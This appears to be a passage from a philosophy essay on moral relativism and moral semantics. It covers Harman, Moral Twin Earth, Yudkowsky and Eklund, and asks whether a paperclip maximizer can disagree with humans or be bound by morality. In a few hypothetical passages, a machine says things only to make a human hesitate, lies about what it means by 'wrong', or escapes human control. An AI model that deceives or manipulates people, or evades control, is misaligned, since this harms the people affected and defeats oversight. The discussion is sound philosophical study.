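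The number of deaths doesn't explain the oddness. Harman asks us to imagine someone who views Stalin favourably and believes that Stalin foresaw millions of murders, dreaded them, and went ahead in anguish because he expected the alternative to be worse. It sounds less odd to tell this person that it was still wrong of Stalin to do it, since this imagined Stalin felt the force of the reasons against the murders.

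So Harman could say that draining the reservoir is wrong, and deny only that it is wrong *of the maximizer* to drain it. This makes his view easier to accept, but it also means he hasn't told us what makes the draining wrong. He neither asserts nor denies that there are objective standards for judgments of that kind.

Some people would go further and say that the visitors ought to leave us alone. In *Relativism, Truth, and Testing*, Harman makes the visitors invulnerable Martians with "no reason whatsoever" to refrain from harming us, and describes three responses from his students. Some said it would not be wrong for the Martians to harm people. Others said it would be wrong and that the Martians had a moral reason not to, but gave this up when he reminded them of the stipulation. The rest said they had taken him to mean no reason of *self-interest*, and didn't see how the Martians could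 lack a moral reason.

Harman takes this last reply as a strong sign that a student is not a relativist. He is inclined to think that only relativists would back down, but a student might also back down because a professor pointed out that her answer breaks the rules of the example. He doesn't say how many students gave each answer. The discussions suggest that people's intuitions about the case differ, so basing a theory of what "ought" means on any one intuition is risky.

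Lomasky, in *Harman's Moral Relativism*, agrees that it would be odd to tell the gangster that he ought not to kill Ortcutt, but has a different explanation. He thinks it would be odd because it would be pointless. It is senseless to tell a station wagon that it ought not to have hit a pedestrian, because a car can't respond to reasons. But the gangster can respond to reasons, and if we told him, "You ought to kill Ortcutt, so go and get it over with", he would understand and probably agree. If that sentence makes sense, its denial should too.

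Lomasky also imagines discussing the gangster with someone who is horrified by murder but worries that the gangster promised to carry out the contract, and that people ought to keep their promises. Telling this person "He ought not to kill Ortcutt" would help him think clearly, so the judgment seems to have made sense even when it was pointless to say to the gangster.

This is a good explanation of why we don't lecture gangsters, but Harman could still ask what reason the gangster has to obey. Their dispute depends on whether someone can have a reason that none of their desires supports. Harman says he is assuming the answer is no and leaves a full discussion for another occasion. The example won't change the mind of a reader who thinks that reason alone can give the visitors a motive to spare us.

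### What a group has agreed to

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* defines moral relativism as the view that moral judgments are true or false only relative to a standpoint, such as a culture's, and that no standpoint is uniquely privileged. This view neither implies nor follows from the claim that cultures have radically different values, though people often associate the two. Cultures might differ because some are mistaken, and relativism could be true even if every culture agreed.

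If Harman is right, someone who wants to predict whether it is wrong of the brother-in-law to take the house has to forecast which rules people in the town intend to keep, and on what understanding. Asking what they approve of isn't enough, because people can dislike a rule and still intend to keep it as long as others do, as many do with taxes. They can also approve of a rule they don't intend to keep.

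It also has to decide which agreement matters. Elin rejects the custom about widows, so she and the brother-in-law have no shared intention to follow it. But they may both intend to follow a more general rule against making neighbours homeless. Her judgment could then be true relative to that rule, even though nearly everyone in town would deny it. People can also appeal to an agreement they don't share. In one of Harman's examples, someone says that, as a Christian, one ought to turn the other cheek, but proposes to hit back.

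Harman bases morality on agreements partly because this explains why we think harming people is worse than failing to help them. Most of us think a doctor must not cut up one healthy patient to save five others. Harman suggests that our principles are a compromise between people with different amounts of wealth and power. Everyone gains from a strong rule against harm, but the rich and strong would gain little from an equally strong rule of mutual aid, since they would do most of the helping. They therefore accept only a weaker rule of aid.

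Lomasky doubts that a bargain explains the difference between harming and not helping, and thinks individual rights explain it better. He cites Christopher New's objection that someone strong but poor may gain nothing by promising not to harm someone weak but rich. Lomasky adds that if the rich were bargaining in their own interest, they would have no reason to accept even a weak duty of charity.

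In the widow's case, the custom may have survived because widows have little to bargain with. That would explain why the town has the custom, but it would be a poor reason to think the custom is fair.

### Fixing the word by our actual responses

Someone who thinks that human responses settle what is wrong need not accept that a society can make torture right by approving of it. They can say that our own actual responses fix what "wrong" refers to, even when we are talking about a society that responds differently, just as the actual substance we call "water" fixes what that word refers to when we talk about other possible worlds.

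In *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity*, Vallentyne (1995) examines theories on which an act is wrong if certain beings would disapprove of it when considering it under certain conditions. He asks whose responses count when we judge acts in other times or possible worlds. On a non-rigid version, the responses that count might be those of the society where the act takes place. If a change in the atmosphere led people to approve of torturing others for fun, the torture would then be permissible. Vallentyne thinks this result is crazy. We could reduce the problem by asking what these people would approve of if they were informed, rational and benevolent, but then much depends on how far we idealize them.

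On one rigid version, the responses that count are those of the *speaker's* society at the time of speaking. The two versions give different results for the sentence "Torturing people for fun is wrong", said about torture that takes place after the change in the atmosphere:

| Who says it | Non-rigid version | Rigid version |
|---|---|---|
| People now | False | True |
| People after the change | False | False |

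Vallentyne argues that the rigid version is a form of objectivism. Our disapproval picks out some feature of acts, such as the pain they cause, and wrongness is that feature, whatever anyone later feels about it. His argument relies on the two assumptions about properties that Jackson's critics dispute, but Vallentyne adopts them as part of what he means by a property.

To judge a society's acts on the non-rigid version, a predictor would have to forecast that society's responses. On the rigid version, it could study our responses until it found the feature they pick out, then look for that feature in acts anywhere.

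The bottom row of the table shows a limit of the rigid version. People living after the change could fix the reference of their own word by *their* actual responses. Their word would be as rigid as ours and would pick out an equally objective feature. They would speak truly in saying that the torture "isn't wrong", as we would in saying that it is.

This would be harmless if the word were "water". A visitor from Twin Earth who calls XYZ "water" has made no mistake and missed nothing important. But most of us think that people who enjoy torture have missed something. Fixing the reference of "wrong" stops later changes in attitude from affecting what *our* word covers, but it gives no reason to start from our attitudes rather than other people's. It also doesn't settle whether to start from Elin's responses, her town's or humanity's.

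### The case for the species

In *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky argues that each speaker's own brain determines what that speaker's word "right" refers to. He speaks of humans in general because he expects their brains to be similar enough to pick out much the same standard.

His main reason is the psychological unity of humankind, meaning that people everywhere share the same basic mental design. He also thinks that people arguing about morality are drawn to symmetry, simplicity and principles that apply to everyone. He therefore doubts we can be certain that any present disagreement between people is unresolvable, even one that seems to be about values. If he is right, the townspeople might come to agree with Elin after hearing enough arguments, and it would hardly matter whether we spoke of her values, the town's or humanity's.

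In Yudkowsky's example of the three people who find a pie, the idea of equal shares will occur to all of them if they are human. If the one who insists on the whole pie is a psychopath, the other two might settle the dispute without violence, through politics and game theory, but Yudkowsky says this would not be the same as agreeing on values. He leaves open whether they could persuade the psychopath to take a pill that made him more human, and whether they could justify forcing him to take it.

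Psychopaths are human, so "human values" can't mean the values of every human being. On Vallentyne's simple formula, an act is wrong only if *every* relevant being disapproves of it. If all humans are relevant, taking the whole pie isn't wrong as long as one psychopath approves of it. Vallentyne accepts that some acts may be neither permissible nor impermissible because the relevant beings disagree, but he thinks a theory is implausible if it leaves too many acts in that category.

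Yudkowsky hopes for agreement only among people who are more or less "neurologically intact". If this means people with typical brains, it seems possible for someone with an unusual brain to notice an injustice that everyone else has missed. If it means people who can recognize a fair division, we have used our idea of fairness to decide whose idea of fairness counts. Yudkowsky could reply that what is fair doesn't depend on what anyone thinks is fair. But if the psychopath has his own word for taking everything, his case is the same as that of the community that fixed its word by different responses.

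The pie is also an easy case, because nobody has a special claim to it. If one of the three had baked it and another hadn't eaten for two days, some people would favour the baker, some the hungry person, and some would still give everyone a third. They could all want to treat like cases alike and still disagree about which differences matter. Yudkowsky says that if people knew all the facts and had a million years to think, their conclusions might be much closer than their present arguments, but adds that they might not be.

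Yudkowsky doesn't think a reaction is part of morality just because it is common. He imagines someone who calls his disgust at interracial marriage a moral intuition. Yudkowsky replies that there is no general rule that we should obey our intuitions, and argues that such a marriage hurts nobody if both partners consent. A predictor of the species' values would therefore need to know which reactions are widespread and which ones people would keep after hearing arguments like this.

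Evidence on how much people agree is mixed. People who agree about rescuing a drowning toddler may still disagree about whether women must veil their faces. It is also easy to mistake one group's values for everyone's, as Delphi's verdict on eating with the left hand in India showed.

Even people who live side by side can want very different things. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a group of humans who appeared in the 1960s and mainly want to spend their money making paperclips. They keep neat stacks of paperclip boxes in their back yards, and the richer ones own warehouses. They are also kind, cooperative and law-abiding. By ordinary liberal standards, their neighbours have as little to complain about as they would if these people collected stamps.

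This group differs from the maximizer in that its members don't take other people's water. This suggests that people can live together on good terms if they respect one another's lives and property, even if they disagree about what is ultimately worth having. Yudkowsky would say that this isn't agreement on values, but it could still be an agreement in Harman's sense.

Carlsmith thinks that being nice involves giving some weight to what others want, including beings whose values differ from ours. So even if human values fix what "right" refers to, beings other than humans could still matter. For example, that standard could forbid us to torture aliens.

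Whose values "wrong" refers to may depend on how people use the word, and they may not all use it the same way. Elin might defer to her town about how to dress at a funeral, rely on her own conscience about the widow's house, and think torture would be wrong even if every human approved of it. A predictor that knew her well could tell these uses apart. But if someone asked her whose values she meant when she said it was wrong to make the widow leave, she might find she had never decided.

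## Whether a human and a paperclip maximizer can disagree about what is right

Elin and the brother-in-law who wants the house seem to disagree about whether it is wrong to make the widow leave, and they have far more in common than a human and a paperclip maximizer do. Suppose the maximizer is about to melt down a city for its metal. A human says, "Turning the city into paperclips is wrong", and the machine answers, "It is not wrong." The machine isn't lying, because it uses "wrong" for any act that leads to fewer paperclips than it could otherwise have made, and it avoids such acts. Yudkowsky would say the two aren't disagreeing, any more than a paperclip maximizer and a pencil maximizer are. But many people would feel that the machine has denied what the human said.

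### Moral Twin Earth

The best-known argument about such cases, by Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons, targets a form of moral realism that treats moral facts as natural facts. In *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step* (1996), they find that David Brink, Richard Boyd and Peter Railton share a theory of meaning on which "good" and "right" work much like scientific words for natural kinds. On Boyd's causal theory of reference, a word refers to whatever property regulates how a community uses it. H2O regulates our use of "water", and some natural property, such as promoting human well-being, regulates our use of "right".

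The argument against this theory has four premises and a conclusion:

1. If the causal theory is true of "right", the word refers in each community to the property that regulates its use there.
2. There could be two communities that use "right" to guide action in the same way, although different properties regulate their uses.
3. On the causal theory, someone from one community who calls an act right would then not contradict someone from the other who says it isn't right. They would be talking past each other.
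4. But they would contradict each other.
5. So the causal theory is false of "right".

To illustrate the second premise, imagine people on Earth approve of whatever produces the most happiness and resent anyone who chooses something else. On Moral Twin Earth, people approve of acts they could will as a universal law and resent acts that fail this test. Both communities use "right" when they reason about people's well-being, normally do what they call right, and give it great weight in their decisions. A traveller from Earth says it is right to kill an innocent person to save many others, and her twin says it isn't.

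The fourth premise rests on our intuition about this conversation. If the traveller were arguing with someone from Putnam's Twin Earth about whether a puddle was water, learning some chemistry would end the argument, since each could accept that the other's word refers to a different liquid. But if she learned that happiness regulates her word "right" and a universal law regulates her twin's, they would still be arguing about whether to kill someone.

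Hare, whose earlier work inspired Horgan and Timmons, gave a similar example in 1997, in which one culture thinks it wrong to fight for one's country and another thinks it wrong not to. He thought the two cultures clearly contradict each other, because people use "wrong" to condemn things, and one culture condemns fighting while the other refuses to. He argued that if naturalists were right, "wrong" would have a different sense in each culture and both could be speaking truly, which he called relativism. Eklund (2012), in *Alternative Normative Concepts*, thinks "relativism" is the wrong name for the problem. A Briton and an American can point at the same food and truly say "that is chips" and "that is not chips", because they use the word for different foods, and this doesn't make the truth about chips relative. Naturalists still face a difficulty, because people who argue about whether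 killing is wrong seem to disagree, not just to use "wrong" in different senses.

### Accepting the result or redescribing the case

Boyd considered a historical version of the problem. In the sixteenth century, many people believed in the divine right of kings, so the well-being of kings and aristocrats, rather than of people in general, might seem to have regulated their talk of rights. Boyd replied that human well-being in general regulated it all along, and that people had made mistakes about what it required. But the argument needs only the possibility that two communities have words with the same role that refer to different properties. Eklund points out that Boyd's reply is a speculation about history, perhaps a reasonable one, and doesn't rule this out.

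Boyd also considered accepting that possibility. He thought it would do little damage to realism, because the facts each community was investigating would still not depend on its members' beliefs about them. On this view, the human's sentence about the city is true because melting it would harm people, and the machine's is true because melting it would produce paperclips. But the human would probably think this description leaves out what she objects to, which is that the machine is going to melt the city.

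David Merli and David Copp suggest that the speakers in these cases disagree about what to do, all things considered, even if they don't disagree about what is *morally* right. That fits the exchange about the city quite well, since the human is against melting it and the machine is for it. It fits the original case less well, because the two travellers also seem to disagree about morality.

Other critics doubt the intuition itself. Janice Dowell argues that ordinary speakers don't understand enough about how words get their meanings to judge whether they disagree with speakers of an imaginary language. Merli objects that the story doesn't explain how the twins' word came to refer to something different, and Eklund agrees that our reaction might change if it did. Jorn Sonderholm also tries to debunk the intuition, and Horgan and Timmons reply to him in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin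 Earth*.

### Väyrynen's simple escape

In *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, Väyrynen argues that critics have overlooked part of Boyd's theory. For Boyd, a word refers to a property only if the causal links between them tend, over time, to make what people say with the word approximately true of that property. So "good" refers to moral goodness only if at least some people are fairly good at finding out about moral goodness in ordinary circumstances. They can still make serious mistakes. Boyd thinks, for example, that Newton's followers referred to mass and energy despite being badly wrong about space and time.

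Suppose the two communities keep reasoning about what is good, without bias or bad luck. If their views converge, Boyd can say that they were probably talking about the same property all along and had rival theories of it. This fits our intuition that they disagreed.

If their views never converge, at most one of the communities is on the way to the truth about goodness. Väyrynen thinks at least one of three things must then be true:

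- "Good" plays a different role in the two communities.
- One community began with too many false beliefs about goodness to correct them by reasoning.
- One community uses methods that aren't reliable for finding out about goodness, though they may be reliable for finding out about something else.

He argues that in each case it is no longer clear that the two communities refer to the same thing, and Horgan and Timmons's argument requires this to be clear. If a community reasoned carefully and without bias for a thousand years and got steadily further from the truth about goodness, we might well wonder whether it was reasoning about goodness.

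This is a good defence against the original argument, but it depends on Boyd's condition about tending towards the truth, and Väyrynen doesn't claim to settle whether that condition is plausible. The defence also doesn't show that communities whose views never converge are disagreeing, and only makes us less confident that they are.

The human and the machine will certainly not converge, because the machine already knows every argument the human could give and what she would conclude from it, and none of this affects which acts it calls "wrong". On Boyd's theory, as Väyrynen explains it, the machine's word "wrong" therefore doesn't refer to wrongness, so its answer doesn't contradict what the human said.

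### The alien nurse

Sinhababu's *One-Person Moral Twin Earth Cases* avoids the dispute over what counts as disagreement by removing one of the speakers. In its example, an astronaut wakes up in an alien hospital after a crash. The nurse knows that the astronaut comes from one of two nearly identical planets, C-Earth or D-Earth, but not which. She asks whether it would be right to push a man off a bridge to stop a trolley that will otherwise kill five people. The astronaut says it would clearly be wrong.

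The nurse explains that people on D-Earth would agree, because treating others as ends in themselves regulates their moral concepts. On C-Earth, total happiness regulates people's moral concepts, and after thousands of years of careful debate, they have concluded that one should push the man. She later returns with the news that the astronaut comes from C-Earth. The crash must have scrambled the part of the brain that makes moral judgments.

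If the causal theory is true, the astronaut has now learned that it is right to push the man. Sinhababu thinks this is wrong, because the news doesn't settle the moral question. He contrasts it with two similar cases. If the astronaut learned that brain damage had confused her about chemistry, and that XYZ regulates the word "water" on her planet, she would accept that water is XYZ. If she remembered her friend Ben as short, and then learned that the man she had always called "Ben" was tall, she would accept that Ben is tall.

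A utilitarian might be happy to learn that C-Earth's view is correct. Sinhababu therefore adds K-Earth, where the word "right" applies to killing strangers because of what regulates its use. Few people who learned that they came from K-Earth would start to approve of killing strangers.

Sinhababu's other case is set on a planet like ours. An educated person there has always assumed that racism, sexism and contempt for the poor distort people's moral views and will gradually lose their influence. After some alarming elections, she wonders whether these were the strongest influences on moral concepts all along, and the recent concern for everyone's happiness was an accident. If so, the causal theory implies that racism is right. Sinhababu says that if he turned out to be wrong about what regulates the words "water" and "right", he would start believing that water is XYZ, but not that racism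 is right.

Boyd's defenders could answer that a concept shaped mainly by racism gives people no reliable way to find out what is right, so their word "right" doesn't refer to rightness. Then the theory wouldn't imply that racism is right. But the reformers on that planet speak the same language as the racists, so on this answer they couldn't use the word to say that racism isn't right, which seems to be what they are saying.

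Alien Nurse also raises the question of whether, on Yudkowsky's view, a speaker's word refers to something new when her values change. He thinks her own brain determines what the word refers to, so the history of C-Earth doesn't determine what the astronaut's word refers to. But the crash may have changed her values, much as the pill changed Maya's. If her word still refers to her old standard, pushing the man may be right. If it refers to her new one, she says something true when she calls pushing him wrong, and so does Maya when she takes the pill and calls killing "right" in a new sense.

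### Properties that attract reference

Sinhababu credits Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson with seeing that the causal theory gives a community's surroundings too much influence over what moral words refer to. Their solution is reference magnetism. On this view, some properties are more natural than others, meaning that they mark real divisions in the world, and words tend to refer to these properties even when people's use doesn't fit them perfectly. For example, people once called some lumps of pyrite "gold", but their word still referred to the element, which is a more natural category than "gold or pyrite".

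If rightness is a property of this kind, the word "right" could refer to it in both communities. The travellers would then be talking about the same thing, and at least one would be mistaken. This explains their disagreement well, provided that moral properties are unusually natural and that their naturalness is enough to make the word refer to the same property despite the differences in use.

Eklund's discussion of a proposal by the philosopher Ted Sider suggests a further problem. Sider proposes that disputes about beauty are really about whose aesthetic words mark the most natural divisions. Suppose two communities have different tastes in food, and everything that one of them finds tasty happens to contain a particular chemical. That community's word "tasty" picks out a more natural property, but we wouldn't conclude that its members have better taste. Similarly, a property might be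 the most natural of those close to what we mean by "right" without being the one that should guide us.

Reference magnetism is also less promising for the exchange about the city. The machine's use of "wrong" fits the loss of paperclips almost perfectly, so the attraction would have to be extremely strong to make the word refer to harm to people. Reference magnetism might even favour the machine's meaning, since the number of paperclips in the world looks like a simpler property than human well-being.

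### Disagreeing without meaning the same thing

Everyone so far has assumed that if the speakers mean different things by "right", they aren't disagreeing about what is right. Elliott and Isserow reject this assumption in *Moral Kombat*. They defend analytic naturalism, a view associated with Frank Jackson. On this view, a word like "obligatory" refers to whatever best fits the word's role in a community's folk morality, meaning the principles behind its members' moral opinions and practices. Two communities with different folk moralities may therefore use "obligatory" to refer to different things.

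Elliott and Isserow distinguish disagreements, which are conflicts between people's beliefs, from disputes, which are conversations where people try to express such conflicts. In one of their examples, Kano tells Sonya that it is fine to torture "conscious" beings for fun, but in his language "conscious" means "able to speak". Sonya misunderstands him, yet they still disagree, because she thinks it is wrong to torture any conscious being, including those that can speak.

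In another example, a match will begin when it next rains. Kano sees storm clouds to the east and says the match will begin soon. Sonya answers that the wind is blowing from the west. Both statements could be true, but she still disagrees with him about when the match will begin.

Suppose Sonya says that giving to charity is obligatory, and Kano, who comes from a community with a different folk morality, says it isn't. Both statements may be true, because Sonya and Kano may use "obligatory" to refer to different things. But Sonya will also believe that people usually have strong reasons to give, apart from self-interest, and Kano will believe that they don't. They can disagree about these reasons without sharing any moral concept.

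The explanation works only if the two folk moralities connect to the rest of life in similar ways. Elliott and Isserow imagine a community that calls an act "right" only if it exercises the heart, and says that "obligatory" acts lead to weight loss and a longer life. We would conclude that its members were talking about fitness.

The machine falls between Kano and these fitness enthusiasts. Its word "wrong" lacks a connection to anyone's well-being, one of the features that Horgan and Timmons gave the language of Moral Twin Earth. But the word does guide choices. If the machine also has the idea of what it ought to do all things considered, the human can believe that the machine ought to spare the city while the machine believes that it ought not to. Elliott and Isserow think someone could have this idea without any moral concepts. In their example, purely self-interested people could use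 it to weigh practical reasons against reasons for believing something.

This moves the problem to the word "ought", which the human and the machine may also use differently. Elliott and Isserow discuss this possibility for two human-like communities. They reply that if two sets of norms have similar connections to outside facts, such as how people behave, but apply "ought" to different acts, the norms will probably imply conflicting claims about those facts. That is plausible for Sonya and Kano, but much less so for a machine that predicts human behaviour perfectly. If the human is also well informed, there may be no such fact for them to disagree about, so whether they disagree at all would depend on whether they mean the same thing by "ought".

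David Plunkett and Tim Sundell also think people can disagree while meaning different things by the same word. They suggest that some disputes are about how to use a word. For example, two people may agree on every detail of a delivery driver's working conditions and still argue about whether he is an "employee", because employees get sick pay. An argument about whether an act is "wrong" could likewise be about which acts to use the word for, and it would matter because people avoid and punish what they call wrong.

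The human and the machine could have an argument like this if the machine cared what people called "wrong". It might care if people would stop defending the city once they stopped calling its destruction "wrong". But the human seems to be worried about the people in the city, not about a word. Plunkett and Sundell could answer that the two worries aren't separate, because in deciding what to call "wrong" we are deciding what to oppose. Sinhababu designed Alien Nurse partly to avoid this explanation, since the astronaut is alone and has nobody to argue with about words, though she could still be deciding how to use the word herself.

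### Whether there could be a different "ought"

Suppose the human and the machine each have a word they use to settle what to do after weighing every consideration. Eklund asks whether there could be a community that uses "right" and "ought" exactly as we do in deciding what to do, but whose words apply to different acts. He writes the other community's word as "ought*". He means what we ought to do all things considered, not only morally, so we can't escape the question by saying the disagreement is really about what to do.

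If two words with the same role in deciding what to do must refer to the same property, several well-known theories are false. On Boyd's theory, what a community's moral word refers to depends on what causes the community to use it as it does. On Jackson's theory, it depends on the community's folk morality. Both theories therefore allow two communities' words to have the same role in deciding but refer to different properties.

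If the answer is yes, we have to say what is at issue between the two communities. Eklund imagines that the others are about to sacrifice an innocent child for the greater good. We tell them they ought not to do it. They agree, but say that they ought* to. We object that what they ought* to do isn't what they really ought to do. They agree again, and add that what one ought to do isn't what one really ought* to do. Everything they say is true, but when they go on to sacrifice the child, we may feel that they have missed something.

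It is hard to say what speakers who use "ought*" in place of our "ought" have missed. In our language it is trivial that people ought to follow "ought", and in theirs it is just as trivial that people ought* to follow "ought*". So perhaps there is a real question about which word to live by, but nobody can state it. Many philosophers would be uncomfortable with such a question. It would also raise a new kind of doubt, since we might know everything about what we ought to do and still be tragically mistaken in living by "ought".

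If instead there is no further question, then we care about what we ought to do, the other community cares about what it ought* to do, and neither is making a mistake. Eklund thinks it would then be complacent to keep giving what we ought to do the same importance as before, since the other community could defend its own word in the same way. Clarke-Doane's "ought-twin" and the maximizer's "clight" raise the same worry.

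Yudkowsky would presumably be happy to be complacent, since he sees no neutral standard for choosing between the two words and doesn't think we should want one.

The problem would be smaller if all possible versions of "ought" agreed about most acts, because we could then be confident about the acts that every version favours. Eklund replies that anyone who says this has in effect changed theories, because they now care most about what all the versions have in common rather than what our own "ought" happens to refer to. The human's and the machine's versions would also agree only by accident, for example about repairing a bridge that carries both commuters and wire for paperclips.

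Ralph Wedgwood's theory implies that the answer to Eklund's question is no. He considers a word that means roughly "better to do, all things considered". If you accept that one act is better in this sense than another, you are committed to preferring it. The word refers to whatever relation between the acts makes that preference correct, so any word that commits its users to preferences in the same way refers to the same relation. The human and the machine would then disagree, and at least one would be mistaken. The theory requires a goal that makes preferences correct or incorrect for anyone who reasons about what to do. Eklund presents the theory as a promising solution but doesn't argue that it is true.

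### What each theory implies about the exchange

The table assumes that the machine uses "wrong" in its own way, as described at the start, and that each sentence is true if the theory is right about what the speaker's word refers to.

| Theory | Human's "wrong" refers to | Machine's "wrong" refers to | Can both speak truly? | Do they disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boyd's causal theory, with Väyrynen's defence | What harms human well-being | What reduces paperclips | Yes | Not in what they say |
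| Reference magnetism | A highly natural property close to human use | The same property, if its attraction is strong enough | Only if the attraction is too weak | Only if the attraction is strong enough |
| Analytic naturalism, with Elliott and Isserow's defence | What best fits human folk morality | What best fits the machine's norms | Yes | Yes, if they share an "ought" |
| Plunkett and Sundell | What the human uses it for | What the machine uses it for | Yes | Yes, if both care how to use the word |
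| Wedgwood, if "wrong" means "not to be done, all things considered" | What it is incorrect to choose | The same | No | Yes |
| Yudkowsky | What human values forbid | What reduces paperclips | Yes | No |

The theories differ less if the machine learned "wrong" from people and means by it whatever they mean, as Putnam does with "elm". Its answer then contradicts what the human said, so the two can't both be true. Since the machine knows so much about people, the most likely explanation is that it is lying.

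Horgan and Timmons argued that, on Jackson's theory, beings with a different folk morality couldn't have our moral concepts. Elliott and Isserow reply that someone who understands how the concepts of one folk morality relate to each other and to the world can also understand a different arrangement. So the machine could learn our word, keep its own, and say, "It is wrong, but it isn't clight." The human could accept both claims, and the two would still oppose each other over the city despite agreeing about everything they had said.

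In a third version, the machine never blames or criticizes anyone, asks whether a choice is justified or thinks about what it ought to do. It ranks its plans by the number of paperclips they would produce and carries out the top one. It says "It is not wrong" only because this will make the human hesitate for a minute. Elliott and Isserow's explanation doesn't apply here, because the machine has no "ought" to share with the human. Wedgwood's doesn't apply either, because no word plays the right role in how the machine decides. Hare would say that the machine isn't condemning the destruction of the city, but that isn't enough for disagreement, since a flood doesn't condemn it either. The human may still be right that destroying the city is wrong, and she has good reason to try to stop the machine, but she isn't disagreeing with it, because it has no opinion on the matter.

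## Whether morality binds every rational agent

On Yudkowsky's account, a maximizer that melts down a city does something wrong but makes no error of reasoning, because it was never trying to find out what is right. Some philosophers think such an agent may still be making a mistake, even if it has no opinion about right and wrong. They hold that morality isn't about human values in particular, and that an agent who ignores it is irrational or is overlooking reasons that apply to everyone. If they are right, morality has the authority over the maximizer that critics say is missing from Yudkowsky's account.

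### The argument from being an agent

One way to defend this view is to derive morality from what it takes to be an agent. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, traces this approach to Immanuel Kant and suggests that Christine Korsgaard has defended it best. On this approach, anyone who seeks a consistent policy for acting in the world is thereby committed to acting ethically.

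Suppose the maximizer drains the reservoir because it needs the water for its project. An agent that deliberates has to treat some considerations as reasons, and a Kantian will say that a reason that applies to one agent applies to any other in the same position. If needing the water is a reason for the maximizer to take it, the residents' need is equally a reason for them to take it back. The maximizer doesn't want the residents to act on the principle it is acting on, so it is inconsistent.

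But the maximizer could act on a different principle, such as "use water in whatever way produces the most paperclips". It can consistently want everyone to follow this principle, since that would produce more paperclips. A Kantian might answer that an agent has to value its own ability to set goals before it can value anything else, and must then value the same ability in others. It isn't clear that the maximizer has to do this. It would melt down its own processors if that led to more paperclips, so it seems to value its abilities only as a means.

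Allan Gibbard raised a similar problem for Korsgaard in 1999. He pointed out that there could be a thoroughly coherent Caligula, a version of the cruel Roman emperor who wants as much suffering as possible. This Caligula could have consistent beliefs, plan well and hope that everyone would join in.

Sharon Street thinks people like the coherent Caligula, whom she calls ideally coherent eccentrics, need not be making any mistake. She denies that anything is valuable independently of the attitudes of those who value things. On one version of this view, a person has a reason to do something if they would still think so after testing all their judgments against one another. Someone who thinks he has reason to treat foreigners worse than his neighbours may be mistaken, because that judgment might not survive the test. Caligula's judgments would all survive, so he would have reason to torture people,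 although we would have reason to stop him.

### Reasons that apply to anyone

Derek Parfit thought a person could have no false beliefs and still care about the wrong things. His best-known example is a man who cares about his pleasures and pains on every day except future Tuesdays. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. He knows that he will be the one who suffers, and that when Tuesday comes he will mind the pain as much as anyone. Parfit concluded that this preference is irrational. On a view like this, anyone has a reason to avoid agony, whatever day it falls on and whatever they care about. An agent that preferred paperclips to all living things could be irrational in the same way.

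In 2009, Street replied by describing in more detail how such a person would live. Her character Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic. Hortense knows that on Tuesday she will be horrified and try to cancel. She therefore has to plot against herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital, and her Tuesday self will know the whole plan. We can call Hortense irrational because her plans conflict, without assuming that agony gives everyone a reason to avoid it.

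Street also describes a coherent version of the man, a being that evolution has given an unusual weekly cycle. On Tuesdays he still feels pain, but it doesn't bother him, so he can book operations for that day without conflict. Petersen agrees that this version of the man is coherent, but thinks that's because he has a fairly ordinary preference to avoid the distress that pain normally causes.

Neither character is quite the man Parfit described. In *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Richard Chappell objects that a change of preferences at midnight complicates the example. To avoid this, we can imagine someone without inner conflict, who hates the pain on Tuesday but never regrets booking the operation, much as a runner in agony may not regret entering a marathon. Parfit's defenders will say that this person still had a strong reason to pay for the anaesthetic. Street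 can say that he seems odd to us, but that nothing in his own outlook counts against his choice. They disagree about whether anyone can have a reason that nothing in their outlook supports. Harman also denied that anyone can when he discussed the visitors from space.

Bostrom points out that Parfit's man could still be excellent at achieving his goals. The maximizer could likewise outwit everyone while being irrational in Parfit's sense.

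Even if Parfit is right about the man's own pain, it doesn't follow that the maximizer has reason to care about the residents' thirst. The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought the distinction between one individual and another was real and fundamental, and couldn't see how to prove it irrelevant to what a person should ultimately aim at. Parfit tried to undermine the distinction by arguing that what makes someone the same person over time is less deep than we suppose.

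### Learning ethics from an unfinished goal

Petersen thinks this point about persons applies especially well to machines, and he uses it to argue that a superintelligence might become ethical by working out what its own goal is. His example is a paperclip maximizer, whose goal leaves open whether staples count, and whether a clip counts if it is 20 nanometres long, is so flimsy that it would snap, or exists only in a computer simulation. Programmers couldn't answer every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn the details of its own goal.

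The machine needs a standard for correcting its goal, because otherwise any change is arbitrary and it hasn't learned anything. But that standard then looks like its real goal. Petersen answers that the machine can use overall coherence as its standard, which is too formal to count as a goal itself. For example, if its goal both requires and forbids clips under 20 nanometres, it has to resolve the conflict by considering what else it believes and wants.

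Petersen then argues that a coherent machine has to consider more than its present self. Hortense's plans are incoherent because she treats her Tuesday self as an enemy. Since software can split or copy itself, there may be no sharp line between a machine's future self and a descendant that pursues the same goal. Petersen thinks there may likewise be no sharp line between the machine's past self and the designers who gave it its goal. The machine would therefore ask why they wanted paperclips and conclude that they wanted ones people could use. If the designer was a mad scientist taking revenge on her first boss at an office supply store, the machine would notice that she had got goals from other people too. Eventually it would look for a goal that fitted as well as possible with everyone's, and Petersen thinks this is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

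The inference from what the designers want to what the machine wants is doubtful. A woman may know exactly why her parents raised her to run the family shop and still become a dentist without being incoherent. Petersen could answer that she has settled goals of her own, while the machine is still working out what it wants. But then his argument applies only to a machine whose goal is unfinished. He admits that the argument fails if programmers could specify a simple goal completely, for instance by giving exact tolerances for a paperclip's alloy, shape and size.

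Petersen puts the chance that a superintelligence would automatically be ethical at about 30 percent, because several plausible claims would all have to be true. If five independent claims were each 80 percent likely, the chance of all five being true would be about 33 percent.

### Whether a superintelligence would question its goal

Müller and Cannon, in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), argue that the usual case for fearing a paperclip maximizer uses "intelligence" in two senses. To escape our control, a machine would need general intelligence, which covers every important human ability, including ethical reasoning. But the orthogonality thesis, which says that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve whatever goals one has. Müller and Cannon think a machine with general intelligence could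 reflect on its goals and would realize that it shouldn't kill everyone to make paperclips.

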